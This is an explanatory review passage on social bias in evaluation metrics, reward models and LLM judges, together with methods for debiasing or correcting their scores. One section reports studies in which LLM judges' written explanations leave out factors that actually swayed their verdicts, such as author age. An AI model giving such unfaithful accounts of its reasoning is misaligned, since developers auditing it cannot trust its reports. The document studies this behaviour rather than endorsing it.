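Suppose the only feature is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and that 90% of the real photographs of nurses show women. The real set then has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A generated set with equal numbers of women and men has a distance of (0.9 − 0.5)² + (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.20 from the real set. A set with only women has a distance of (0.9 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.10, which is a better score because it is lower. If the feature took the values 0 and 2 instead, both distances would be four times as large. If no feature reflected gender, both would be zero.

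The model that supplies the features therefore determines which differences affect the distance. Kabra and Balakrishnan (2024) tested this in *F?D* with 1,427 generated faces and altered versions of each, for instance with a hat, longer hair or darker skin. They made pairs of sets that differed in how many faces had a given alteration, and measured the distance between the sets with six models.

With Inception, the distance was most sensitive to hats, and blurring the eyes hardly changed the features. The distance was more sensitive to skin tone with models trained on faces. One of these, trained to classify race, age and gender, also made it much more sensitive to hair length than a model trained to recognise individuals did, presumably because hair length helps to predict gender. A developer who relied on the usual Inception-based distance might therefore notice too few hats sooner than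 too few dark-skinned faces.

Kabra and Balakrishnan recommend CLIP's features, which responded to every change they tested. Sensitivity to skin tone is useful because a distance that ignored it could not detect that a generator had left out dark-skinned people. The altered faces are imperfect counterfactuals, though, because a model that lengthens someone's hair may also change other features.

The choice of features can change which group appears worse off. *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration* (2024) used a related distance to compare how well software repaired damaged pictures of faces. Older Asian people appeared to get better results than older people of other groups when the distance used Inception's features, but worse results when it used features from CLIP or two other models.

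## Tests of LLM judges and text reward models

Text reward models and LLM judges take a prompt and an answer as input, and sometimes a note about who wrote the answer. Researchers test them for social bias by naming a different group in the prompt, attributing the answer to a different author, or rewriting the text in another dialect.

### One answer, two users

Suppose two people ask how to save money for the long term, and one mentions being white and the other being Black. If both receive the same sound advice, an unbiased scorer should give it the same score both times. Demir and colleagues' labelling rules make an exception when one version of the prompt is factually impossible, the answer has to name different people (notable women film-makers instead of men, for example), a health risk differs, or the request concerns a resource that differs between groups. Under these rules, 379 of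 their 2,582 prompt pairs should get different answers and 1,737 should get the same answer. For the other 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, the answers may be the same or different.

In October 2026 the researchers used the 1,737 pairs to test Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model. A small language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The researchers kept only the answers with no words, such as "she" or "Black", that would have to change between the two versions of the prompt, and scored each answer under both versions.

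| | White minus Black prompt | Male minus female prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| Average size of the difference, ignoring direction | 0.508 | 0.437 |
| Share of comparisons in which the white or male prompt scored higher | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Average difference, answers written for the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Average difference, answers written for the Black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |

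The model is trained so that if two answers to the same prompt differ by d points, it predicts that a person will prefer the higher-scoring one with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). For d = 0.24 this is 56%, close to chance. But the formula applies only to answers to the same prompt, and the test compares scores under two different prompts. Because training doesn't determine each prompt's baseline, some or all of the 0.24 could be a difference in baselines.

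The last two rows of the table avoid this problem. Answers written for white users score 0.331 higher under the white prompt than under the Black one, while answers written for Black users score 0.153 higher. Switching to the white prompt therefore shifts the gap by 0.178 in favor of answers written for white users, whatever the baselines are. The corresponding shift for gender is 0.291. If two answers tied under the Black prompt, the model would predict a preference of about 54% to 46% for the answer written for white users under the white prompt. The gender shift would turn a tie into 57% to 43%. These shifts are small, but they mean that the reward model favors answers tailored to the user's group even when the group should make no difference.

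A difference in baselines is harmless if a developer only compares answers to the same prompt, as in best-of-N selection. But if the developer applies one threshold to all users, for example by regenerating any answer that scores below 5, answers to Black and female users would fail more often than identical answers to white and male users.

The preference for tailored answers may also affect training. Demir and colleagues trained a small language model with Skywork as the reward model, using only prompts for which the group should make no difference. Skywork rated the model's answers as more helpful after training, but LLM judges found that it treated the groups less equally, with more unrequested remarks about race or gender and more differences in tone and substance. However, the judges agreed with each other only modestly, and the trained model looked less biased than before on a multiple-choice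 test of stereotypes. The less equal treatment fits the preference for tailored answers, but the experiment doesn't isolate that preference as the cause.

### Answers in African American Language

An answer should get the same score when it is rewritten in another dialect, unless the user asked for a particular style or the rewriting made the text unclear. Whether an answer should follow the user's dialect is less clear. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which speakers of African American Language (AAL) found a chatbot that used AAL less desirable than one that used standard English. A lower score for unrequested AAL may therefore match what some of these users want. But a scorer should still be as good at telling good answers from bad ones in AAL as it is in standard English.

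Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models for both faults. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, which pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. They then used 20 grammar and pronunciation rules to translate the prompts and answers into AAL. For instance, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 models picked the better answer less often in AAL. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was significant for 12 models. The largest was from 82% to 75%. For the question about the PIN, one model preferred a refusal in mainstream English but the reply "1234" in AAL.

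The researchers also kept the prompt fixed and changed only the dialect of the answer, which rules out a difference in baselines. Every model scored the mainstream version higher on average. The effect sizes (the average difference divided by a standard deviation) ranged from 0.39 to 0.96 after mainstream prompts and from 0.34 to 0.85 after AAL prompts, so writing the prompt in AAL hardly changed the preference.

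Part of this preference may be due to awkward translation. AAL-speaking linguistics students rated the output of the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, and a good scorer might mark down awkward text in any dialect. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets, nine models significantly preferred the AAL version, six preferred the mainstream version, and two showed no significant preference. However, these texts had no prompt, and tweets are unusual input for a model that learned to score answers.

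The translation is less likely to explain the loss of accuracy, because both answers were translated the same way and neither had an advantage. But awkward wording could still make any pair harder to judge. Comparing AAL with equally awkward mainstream English would show how much of the loss comes from the dialect.

### Questions in another dialect

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, kept the answer fixed and changed the dialect of the question. The study, published in August 2026, gave ten reward models reasoning problems with their correct answers, and found a significant difference between the dialects for eight of them. The direction depended on the topic:

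| Type of problem | Average score with a standard English question minus AAL question |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

It also depended on the stage of training. One reward model built on the base version of Llama 8B scored the standard English questions 0.41 higher on average, while the one built on the instruction-tuned version scored them 0.19 lower. The effects by topic were all small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

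Elle concludes that the models' dialect preferences are real but unstable. The results are evidence against a uniform penalty for AAL. But like the main Skywork result, they compare scores under different prompts, so differences in baseline scores between prompts could produce the same pattern without changing which answer scores higher. Repeating the test with a right and a wrong answer to each question would show whether the dialect of the question affects the choice between them.

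Another experiment used a single prompt, which asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. Words found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 higher on average than words found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". These words differ in meaning and tone as well as dialect, so the gap is weak evidence of how a model would treat two versions of the same sentence.

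### Whose opinions score highest

A reward model can also favour a group by scoring its opinions higher, even if no text mentions the group. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models for this, mostly in 2024, so the results are now history. The study gave them questions from American opinion surveys and scored every answer option. It converted the scores r into shares that add up to 1,

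share of option c = exp(r(c)) / sum of exp(r) over all options

and compared these shares with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For N ordered options, the alignment with a group is 1 − W / (N − 1), where W is the smallest average distance that the answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other.

The level of alignment depended mostly on the model, but the order of the groups was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models agreed most with people from the American South and people with less formal education. They agreed less with people with strong political views and members of some religious groups.

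Elle interprets this as a shared bias in whose opinions the models represent, but the way alignment is calculated could also explain it. Suppose a model scores four options equally, so each gets 25%. If a group's answers split 30%, 20%, 20% and 30%, W is 0.1 and the alignment is 0.97. If another group's answers split 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%, W is 1.05 and the alignment is 0.65. A model with nearly equal scores would therefore seem to represent the most divided groups, and people with strong political views are probably less divided than most. Comparing the models with an artificial one that scores every option equally would test this.

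The same study looked for stereotypes more directly. One dataset asks questions such as who planted a bomb when a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene. When the text doesn't reveal the answer, the right choice is "unknown". One reward model never chose such an option, while another usually did. On a second dataset, two of the models preferred stereotyped sentences, but three others were about as likely to choose a sentence unrelated to the context, which suggests that they understood the task poorly. The seven models showed no common pattern of stereotyping.

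### Labels for the author

When a judge compares two answers, the author's gender or race should make no difference. But a judge that can't check a medical claim has some reason to trust an expert more, though there is much less reason to prefer a short story because its author has a degree.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached invented labels to 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. They asked six LLM judges to choose the better text in each pair and explain why, then repeated each comparison with the labels swapped. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often four of the judges chose the first creative text in a pair when it had the first label than when it had the second.

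| Labels | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educated, uneducated | 8 | 19 | 65 | 46 |
| Old, young | 8 | 7 | 29 | 15 |
| Male, female | −2 | 1 | −6 | −2 |
| Black, white | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

The education label had the largest effect on Qwen3-235B, at 74 points. Labels for a text's date and source also mattered. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points towards texts labelled as being from 2025 rather than 1950.

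Gender and ethnicity had little or no consistent effect. This is evidence against these judges simply preferring male or white authors, but it doesn't rule out smaller biases. With 100 pairs, if one verdict in ten changed after the swap, the standard error would be about 3 points, so a true effect of 5 points could easily be missed. Marioriyad and colleagues describe the measure as the share of verdicts that change, but it is signed, so opposite shifts cancel out.

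The judges' explanations did not reliably show what influenced their choices. None of the six judges' explanations for creative texts mentioned the author's age, even though age affected their choices. Qwen3-235B's explanations mentioned education in 76% of cases for factual answers but only 13% for creative texts, where the education label had its largest effect. Its explanations for factual answers also mentioned ethnicity in 46% of cases, although ethnicity shifted its choices by only 3 points. A developer who searched the explanations for bias would miss the effect of age and might overestimate the effect of ethnicity.

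### Inside the judge

A judge's explanations are unreliable, so it is useful to examine its internal calculations too. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for seven kinds of cue, including length, tone and the supposed opinions of other reviewers. One kind is a note about the author's social identity, such as "provided by an extremist". When Llama 3.1 8B was the judge, unfavourable identity notes lowered scores by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores fell by 0.55 points even for school mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong whoever wrote it. Notes that named a favourably perceived group also lowered scores, by about 0.2 points. But "extremist" describes a person's views, so this is weak evidence about how the judge treats race or gender.

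As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Xu and colleagues recorded the hidden states for the same answer with and without a cue, and used pairs whose scores differed clearly to estimate the direction v in which the cue moves the hidden state h. They then changed the hidden state of one layer directly:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α gave answers without a cue scores like those the cue would have caused, and a negative α returned answers with the cue to roughly their original scores. Random directions of the same length had at most about a tenth of the effect. Replacing v with the direction for a different kind of cue reduced the effect by half or more, but it was still about three to four times that of a random direction. So the biases are distinct but seem to share some mechanisms.

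The experiment shows that movement along v is enough to bias a score, but not that the judge normally becomes biased this way, and Xu and colleagues don't claim that it does. They also used the hidden states to predict when a cue would lower a score. On three sets of questions that the predictor had not seen, it ranked a random affected case above a random unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that saw only the text. The predictor could warn developers about unreliable scores without relying on the judge's explanations, but they would need access to the judge's internals and existing examples of the bias.

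### Searching for unknown biases

All the tests so far begin with a researcher's guess about what might influence a judge. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the guessing. The system starts with seven known biases and a set of answer pairs in which one answer is better. A large "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer to appeal to one of the known biases, for instance by making it longer. If the judge then picks the worse answer, the system asks it to explain its mistake in more depth, and the teacher uses the explanation to propose a new bias. The system merges duplicate biases and tests each new one on separate questions with objectively correct answers. If the judge's error rate rises, the system adds the bias to the list and repeats the cycle, up to four times.

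The system found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small judges. Rewriting the wrong answers to appeal to these biases raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, which is worse than guessing. Lai and colleagues checked that longer or altered answers did not cause the effect. But any increase in errors counts as confirmation of a bias, so a change with no real effect would pass about half the time by chance. The average increase is also too high because it leaves out the candidate biases that failed.

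The paper's two example biases, a preference for novel information and a preference for answers that exactly match a source, do not concern social groups. The design may also miss many social biases because it searches for cues that make a wrong answer beat a right one, whereas the two answers in the nurse example are equally good. A judge could prefer "she" every time without making an error that this system would count. To find such preferences, the system would have to use pairs of equally good answers and record changes in the judge's choice instead of its error rate.

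### Stronger judges

There is some evidence that stronger judges are less biased. In Xu and colleagues' tests, unfavourable cues lowered GPT-4.1's scores by an average of 0.36 points and Qwen3 14B's by 0.94. *BiasScope* found 48 biases in the smallest of three Qwen2.5 models, 27 in the middle one and 19 in the largest. But Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, responded most to the education label. Lai and colleagues used their system to build a harder test, on which four of five strong models did no better than guessing.

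None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, so they can't show whether those models have the same faults. Newer judges may ignore a crude label such as "uneducated" but still react to a name or a dialect, so a good score on the old tests would not show that they are unbiased.

### Taking the gender words out

Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (January 2026) reported evidence in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* that gendered words hardly affected an LLM judge. They asked 13 language models to write pairs of persuasive messages and political arguments, changing only the recipient's gender within each pair. GPT-4o then compared the two texts in each pair on 19 qualities, such as warmth and directness. It rated texts for women as warmer and more emotional, and texts for men as more direct.

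The judge might have inferred these qualities from words like "sister" and "bro". To check this, Pauli and colleagues replaced the gendered words in the texts from one model, Llama 3.3 70B, with neutral ones and repeated the comparison. The average results for the 19 qualities had rank correlations with the original averages of 0.991 for the messages and 0.987 for the arguments. Five swaps between neighbours in a ranking of 19 would give a correlation of 0.991. Using a different judge changed the ranking much more, with correlations of 0.852 and 0.814. Human annotators also found the texts for women warmer and those for men more direct. The differences therefore come mainly from the texts, not from the judge's response to gendered words.

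The check works well for the study's question, but it doesn't show that the judge is free of gender bias. A rank correlation ignores the size of the differences, so it would be 1 even if the gendered words had doubled every average. Averaging over many pairs also lets opposite effects cancel out. And GPT-4o was describing style, where the texts did differ, while a judge of quality has to decide which text is better. When two texts are nearly equal, even a slight effect from one word could decide the result.

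GPT-4o's gender bias varied by task. Its judgements barely changed with gendered words in these messages or with the labels "male" and "female" on creative texts. But when Zaranis and colleagues prompted it to score translations, it penalised wrong feminine forms much more often than wrong masculine ones.

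## Ways to debias a metric or correct its scores

A developer who finds a social bias in a metric can change the model inside it, combine its scores with those of another metric, or adjust the scores afterwards. Someone who only needs an average, for instance to compare two systems, can correct just the average. This often takes less work, but it doesn't help with best-of-N selection, filtering or training, where each output needs a fair score.

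### A debiased language model in the same metric

BERTScore and MoverScore use an off-the-shelf language model, so a developer can replace it with another. *BERTScore is Unfair* tried this with two models called Zari, which other researchers had based on BERT-large and designed to have weaker gender associations. Those researchers made one by continuing BERT's training on Wikipedia with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network so that it relies less on any single correlation. They trained the other from scratch on Wikipedia text in which they had swapped gendered words, so that the text also contained male nurses and female plumbers.

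The table gives the absolute gap for gender and the average Pearson correlation with human ratings for translations into English from ten languages.

| Model inside the metric | BERTScore: gap | BERTScore: correlation | MoverScore: gap | MoverScore: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 4.39 | 0.796 | 6.68 | 0.789 |
| Zari, more dropout | 2.98 | 0.797 | 3.43 | 0.788 |
| Zari, swapped words | 2.09 | 0.794 | 1.86 | 0.777 |

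With swapped words, the gap falls by more than half in both metrics and the average correlations hardly change. Correlations for individual languages can change more. BERTScore's correlation drops from 0.401 to 0.289 for Polish and rises from 0.865 to 0.901 for Japanese.

Swapping in a debiased model takes almost no work once one exists, but few exist, and training one for every language model and every kind of bias would be expensive. The method also fails for BLEURT, because training on human ratings has changed the BERT model inside it. A developer would have to repeat that training on the debiased model, and the ratings might bring back some of the bias.

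BARTScore's bias can be reduced more easily by using only the probability of the reference given the candidate. With BART-large, this lowers the gap from 9.47 to 3.69. The average correlation falls from 0.763 to 0.744, but for German it falls from 0.805 to 0.569, a large loss for anyone evaluating German translations.

### Adapters with two losses

An adapter is a small set of extra layers inserted into a model whose own parameters stay fixed. *BERTScore is Unfair* inserts one into each layer of the metric's language model:

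Adapter(h, x) = W_up · g(W_down · h) + x

Here h is the layer's hidden state and x is the signal that bypasses the layer. W_down compresses h into fewer numbers, g is a simple non-linear function, and W_up expands the result. Training adjusts only the adapters.

To make training data, the researchers took sentences from two public collections and swapped the gendered words, which gave two versions, c₁ and c₂. They also made a neutral reference r by replacing words such as "he" with "person". If M is the original metric and M′ the metric with adapters, the first loss is

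L_debias = (M′(c₁, r) − M′(c₂, r))²

If M′ scores the two versions 0.80 and 0.74, the loss is 0.0036, and it reaches zero when the scores are equal. On its own, this loss has a useless solution, which is to give every text the same score. The second loss prevents that. For ordinary sentence pairs (a, b), it penalises any departure from the original scores:

L_keep = (M(a, b) − M′(a, b))²

The researchers added the two losses without weighting them. They trained on a single consumer graphics card, using about 800,000 examples, half for each loss.

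| Metric | Gap before | Gap after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (BERT-base) | 8.73 | 4.21 | 0.796 | 0.794 |
| BERTScore (BERT-large) | 4.39 | 2.69 | 0.796 | 0.792 |
| BLEURT (BERT-base) | 29.97 | 10.46 | 0.766 | 0.807 |
| BARTScore (BART-base) | 3.67 | 2.35 | 0.775 | 0.767 |

The test sentences about occupations come from a different dataset than the training sentences, so the adapters did more than memorize examples. But BLEURT's remaining gap of 10.46 is larger than BERTScore's was before debiasing. The researchers don't report signed gaps after debiasing, so it is unclear how much of the remaining difference favours stereotypes.

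BLEURT's higher average correlation is odd, because the second loss was meant to keep the scores as they were. A large change in either direction means that this loss partly failed. For German, the correlation fell from 0.832 to 0.758. Polish (0.317 to 0.493) and Inuktitut (0.486 to 0.605) account for nearly three quarters of the rise in the average. The extra training on hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs may have helped BLEURT for reasons unrelated to gender. Training adapters with the second loss alone would test this.

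The correlations also provide little evidence about whether the metric still detects a wrong gender. The first loss rightly applies only when the reference is neutral, but a network can reduce it by becoming less sensitive to gendered words everywhere, which would make the metric more like the gender-blind one in the invented example. *BERTScore is Unfair* doesn't include the obvious test, which is to compare the scores of candidates containing "she" and "he" when the reference contains "she".

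### Adding a metric that counts words

Qiu and colleagues leave CLIPScore as it is and add CIDEr to it with equal weight:

H = CLIPScore(caption, image) + CIDEr(caption, references)

On their photographs, the share of concepts with a significant difference in accuracy between women and men fell from 54.86% to zero. Agreement with expert ratings of captions (Kendall's correlation, multiplied by 100) was 51.5 for CLIPScore, 43.9 for CIDEr and 53.8 for their sum. Adding SPICE, which compares the objects and relations that captions mention, raised it to 55.1, but adding BLEU lowered it slightly to 51.3.

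The test nearly guarantees the first result, because its references state the correct gender. In the example of the woman doctor, CIDEr favors the correct caption by 0.28 points. When CLIPScore favors the wrong caption in the paper's examples, the difference is only 0.02 to 0.04. The sum of the two scores therefore favors the correct caption for both women and men, even though it still includes CLIPScore's bias.

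If the references leave out the gender, the caption with "man" would again get the higher sum for the photograph of a woman reading. CIDEr can't be computed without references, so the method also loses CLIPScore's main advantage, which is that it needs none. A developer filtering millions of web images can't pay people to describe each one, and references from a captioning model would contain that model's gender errors.

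The better agreement with experts is a benefit where references exist, since the references supply information that CLIPScore lacks, but it isn't evidence about gender bias.

### FairQE

Metrics that score translations without a reference need a different solution. FairQE, which Jang and colleagues published in April 2026, keeps an existing quality-estimation metric and uses an LLM when the metric's score seems to depend on gender. Its five components, called agents, are the existing metric and four prompts to GPT-4.1 mini.

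The first prompt is used to find words that bear on gender, from a list of 12 categories. Words in six of the categories settle the gender (such as "she", "aunt" or "Mr"), and words in the other six leave it open (such as "doctor" or "someone"). Two further prompts, one for each type, are used to write feminine, masculine or neutral versions of the translation by changing only the gendered words. The existing metric then scores all the versions. The last prompt is for scoring out of 100, with deductions for each error, and includes the rule that gender must not affect the score if the source leaves it open.

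FairQE next estimates how biased the existing metric is on this sentence. If the source leaves the gender open, the estimate is the spread of the metric's scores:

b_open = highest score − lowest score

If the source settles the gender, the estimate b_clear is the amount by which the metric prefers a wrong version to the right one, or zero if it prefers the right one. The final score mixes the metric's score q with the LLM's score u:

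B = 5 × b_open + 5 × b_clear

w = B / (1 + B)

final score = w × u + (1 − w) × q

Suppose the metric gives the feminine version 0.78 and the masculine version 0.82, there is no neutral version, and the LLM gives both 0.95. Then B is 0.2 and w is 1/6. The final scores are 0.808 and 0.842, which reduces the difference only from 0.040 to 0.033. To halve the difference, the metric's two scores would have to be 0.2 apart.

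In the experiments, the differences shrank more than this. With CometKiwi 22 as the existing metric, the average ratio of feminine to masculine scores over six languages rose from 0.985 to 0.994. On sentences with a clear gender, accuracy rose from 95.0% to 97.3% in Arabic, from 99.2% to 99.7% in German and from 55.3% to 74.0% in Hindi. Neutral translations gained less, and in Spanish the ratio of their scores to those of gendered translations stayed at 0.969.

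One of the paper's failure cases suggests why the differences shrank so much. For a source that mentions "adventurers", CometKiwi 22 scored the Spanish translation with the masculine "aventureros" 0.7605 and the one with the feminine "aventureras" 0.7467, while the LLM gave both 95 out of 100. The first prompt detected a gender cue in the feminine version but not in the masculine one, probably because Spanish also uses the masculine plural for mixed groups. FairQE therefore left the masculine score unchanged and raised the feminine one to 0.8420. The masculine version had led by 0.014, and the feminine version now led by 0.082.

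A final score of 0.8420 implies a weight w of about 0.47 and a spread of about 0.18. The spread is 13 times the difference between the feminine and masculine versions, presumably because a neutral version scored far lower. So the LLM's influence may depend more on how badly the metric rates neutral wording than on any preference between women and men. Because the LLM's scores tend to be higher, any extra cues found in feminine translations raise their scores. This would bring the average ratio closer to 1 without treating the two versions of a sentence equally.

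The correction can also overshoot. With CometKiwi 23 XL, it moved the German ratio from 0.991 to 1.022, which is further from equality. In German sentences that left gender open, the first prompt classified the cue correctly only 67% of the time.

The mixture also improved general accuracy. On English-to-German translations from 2023, its average across four measures of agreement with human ratings was 0.812, compared with 0.743 for CometKiwi 22. However, a simpler prompt that asked GPT-4.1 mini to list translation errors reached 0.830 by itself, so the gain probably comes from adding an LLM, regardless of its effect on gender bias. The mixture does help fairness, since the LLM's score alone had an average gender ratio of 0.983, no better than the original metric's.

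Jang and colleagues put the cost at just under 10 cents per 100 translations, or about $950 per million. That is cheap for evaluating a system, but filtering a large training set this way would cost much more than filtering it with the existing metric.

### Retraining reward models and judges

Developers can try to reduce bias in reward models and LLM judges by adding training examples in which the worse answer carries a misleading cue. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, do this for 12 kinds of cue, including length, confident tone, gender and race. They start with pairs of answers that people have already ranked and have a model rewrite the worse one to contain the cue. They then train the judge to keep preferring the better answer. They use reinforcement learning for judges that write out a verdict. For judges that only output a score, they use contrastive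 learning, which pushes apart the scores of better and worse answers. They report less bias and little loss of general accuracy.

In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a separate model proposes explanations for a reward model's choices, so researchers don't have to name the cues in advance. They keep the explanations that seem unrelated to quality, add the feature each one describes to rejected answers, and train the reward model further on the new pairs.

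Both methods are risky when applied to social groups. If a cue appears only in the worse answers, a model can learn to penalize the cue. That does little harm when the cue is an empty appeal to authority, but if it is a mention of being Black or a woman, the training might replace one bias with its opposite. Adding the cue to the better answers equally often would avoid this, and testing on counterfactual pairs of equally good answers would show whether the bias had reversed.

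Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, instead add fairness constraints to the training objective:

minimise over the model, maximise over λ ≥ 0: L + λ · C

L is the usual loss for predicting which of two answers people preferred, and C measures how far the model violates a constraint. While a violation lasts, its weight λ grows, so ignoring it becomes more and more expensive. The simplest constraint, which they call demographic parity, limits the difference between groups in

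q(g) = average predicted probability of the answer that people preferred, over examples about group g

This is close to requiring equal accuracy across groups, with human choices treated as correct. A reward model can meet this requirement and still reproduce the raters' prejudices. If raters chose the stereotyped answer in 90% of pairs for every group, a model that copied them perfectly would satisfy it. Another constraint, called "counterfactual fairness", only compares groups within categories such as age or education, and doesn't require equal scores within a counterfactual pair.

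Choi and colleagues report their clearest figures on census employment data rather than text. The parity difference fell from 0.037 in the baseline model to 0.007, compared with 0.026 for a method that adjusts decisions after training. Accuracy was 88.9% against the baseline's 87.7%, a difference within the margin of error. They also report less bias in language models trained with the constrained rewards. They prove a bound on the remaining violation, but one part of it shrinks only with the square root of the smallest group's size, so halving that part takes four times as many examples from that group, all with group labels.

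Demir and colleagues describe differences in baseline score between prompts, and none of these methods is sure to remove them. A single threshold for all users could therefore still reject more answers to women than to men, even after retraining.

### Subtracting what an attribute predicts

It is also possible to leave the reward model unchanged and correct its output. Mannering and colleagues did this in October 2026 for image reward models that give attractive faces higher scores. Attractiveness isn't a social group, but the method works for any attribute that a model can estimate. If S is an image's original score, A its predicted attractiveness and Ŝ the corrected score, then

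Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

They choose β₀ and β₁ to minimise

‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ I(A; Ŝ)

The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the original ones. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected score. It measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and is zero when they are independent. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The researchers generated 10,000 faces with each of five image generators. For each generator, they fitted the correction on 1,000 faces and tested it on the other 9,000. For the reward model HPSv3 and pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Over all 20 combinations of reward model and generator, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.06.

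A correlation of 0.33 means that a face one standard deviation more attractive scores about a third of a standard deviation higher on average. Reducing the correlation to 0.09 removes about three quarters of that difference. Removing all of it would be easy, but the first term of the loss discourages larger changes. Mutual information captures any kind of dependence, but the correction is linear, so it could do little if very attractive and very unattractive faces both scored high.

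The correction needs only two numbers and a model that rates attractiveness. Mannering and colleagues' model agreed with human labels of "attractive" or "not attractive" 81% of the time, and they warn that the correction inherits the model's biases. If the model rated the faces of one ethnic group as less attractive, the correction would raise that group's scores even if the reward model had treated the groups equally. The correction may also remove real differences in quality from the scores. Distortion makes a face less attractive and the picture worse, so some correlation between attractiveness and score is justified.

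Because the correction was fitted separately to each generator, it leaves each generator's average score almost unchanged. Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the mutual information, so the best β₁ is the one that keeps the average the same. A generator that leads a ranking because its faces are prettier would therefore keep its lead. A single correction fitted to all the generators together could change the ranking.

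For gender, the same formula would remove an average preference for men, like that of the invented male-favouring metric. It would not correct the invented stereotyping metric, whose preferences cancel out on average. To correct that metric, the formula would have to use whether the output fits a stereotype as the attribute, instead of gender.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) used an earlier version of the idea to remove the effect of length from the scores of 33 reward models, and nearly all of them then chose the better of two answers more often. This is stronger evidence than a lower correlation because it shows that the corrected scores were more accurate. Mannering and colleagues don't report a comparable test.

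### Correcting the average instead

Suppose a researcher uses a classifier to estimate what share of the people in a set of generated images are men. The classifier correctly labels 98% of men and 92% of women. If half of the people are men, it labels 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 8% = 53% of all the people as men. A balanced generator therefore appears to favour men, even though the classifier is accurate.

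Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, reverse this calculation. Their method is called CLEAM. If p̂ is the reported share of men and a_m and a_w are the classifier's accuracies for men and women, the estimated true share is

p = (p̂ − (1 − a_w)) / (a_m + a_w − 1)

In the example, this is (0.53 − 0.08) / 0.90 = 0.50.

The researchers tested CLEAM on about 9,000 hand-labelled faces generated by StyleGAN2, of which 64.2% were women. Using a classifier with an average accuracy of about 97%, the estimated share was 61.0%, which CLEAM corrected to 63.8%, reducing the relative error from 4.98% to 0.62%. With a weaker classifier, 86% accurate, the estimate was 53.2% before correction and 63.6% after. The researchers point out that some earlier papers had claimed fairness improvements of 0.32% to 2.35%, less than the error of an uncorrected classifier.

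CLEAM works only if the classifier's measured accuracies are right. Researchers usually measure them on real photographs, and generated faces may be harder to classify. If the classifier in the example were right about only 88% of the generated women, it would report 55% men, and the correction would give 52% instead of the correct 50%. Poor classifiers also magnify random errors. With an accuracy of 60% for each gender, the formula divides by 0.2, which makes these errors five times as large. The method handles two categories. The labels used to measure the accuracies may also be biased.

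Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023, needs no known accuracies and works with scores as well as categories. People rate a small random sample of the outputs, and the metric scores all of them:

corrected average = metric's average on all outputs + average of (human rating − metric's score) on the sample

Suppose an LLM judge gives 10,000 answers an average of 7.4. On a random 200 of them, the judge's average is 7.5 and the human average is 7.1. The judge scores 0.4 too high on average, so the corrected average for all 10,000 is 7.0. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that this estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, and that it becomes more precise with each further answer the judge scores.

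A good judge can greatly reduce the number of human ratings needed. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 2, their average over 200 answers has a standard error of 0.14. If the differences between rater and judge have a standard deviation of 1, the corrected average has a standard error of about 0.07. Reaching that without the judge would take about 800 human ratings.

A researcher needs a separate sample for each group to correct a social bias. Suppose the judge scores answers to women 0.4 too low and answers to men correctly. With equal numbers of both, a single correction would add 0.2 to each group's average and leave the 0.4 difference in bias between the groups unchanged.

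*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses a constructed example to show the effect of rating a separate sample from each version of a system. A student tests whether a plain-writing mode improves a chatbot, using a judge that rewards long answers. The plain answers are shorter. On 60 items, the judge scores them 0.08 points lower, with a confidence interval from −1.15 to 0.98, so there seems to be no difference between the versions. The student then rates 15 random answers from each version without knowing which is which, and the corrected result favours the plain version.

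If an LLM judge only answers yes or no, a researcher can use either prediction-powered inference or a correction like CLEAM's. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions under which prediction-powered inference is more precise. That method still depends on the raters, because it moves the average towards their judgement, including any bias they have.

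### The methods compared

The effects in this table can't be ranked against each other, because each study measured bias on its own scale.

| Method | Measured bias, before and after | Accuracy or agreement with humans | What it requires | Corrects single scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
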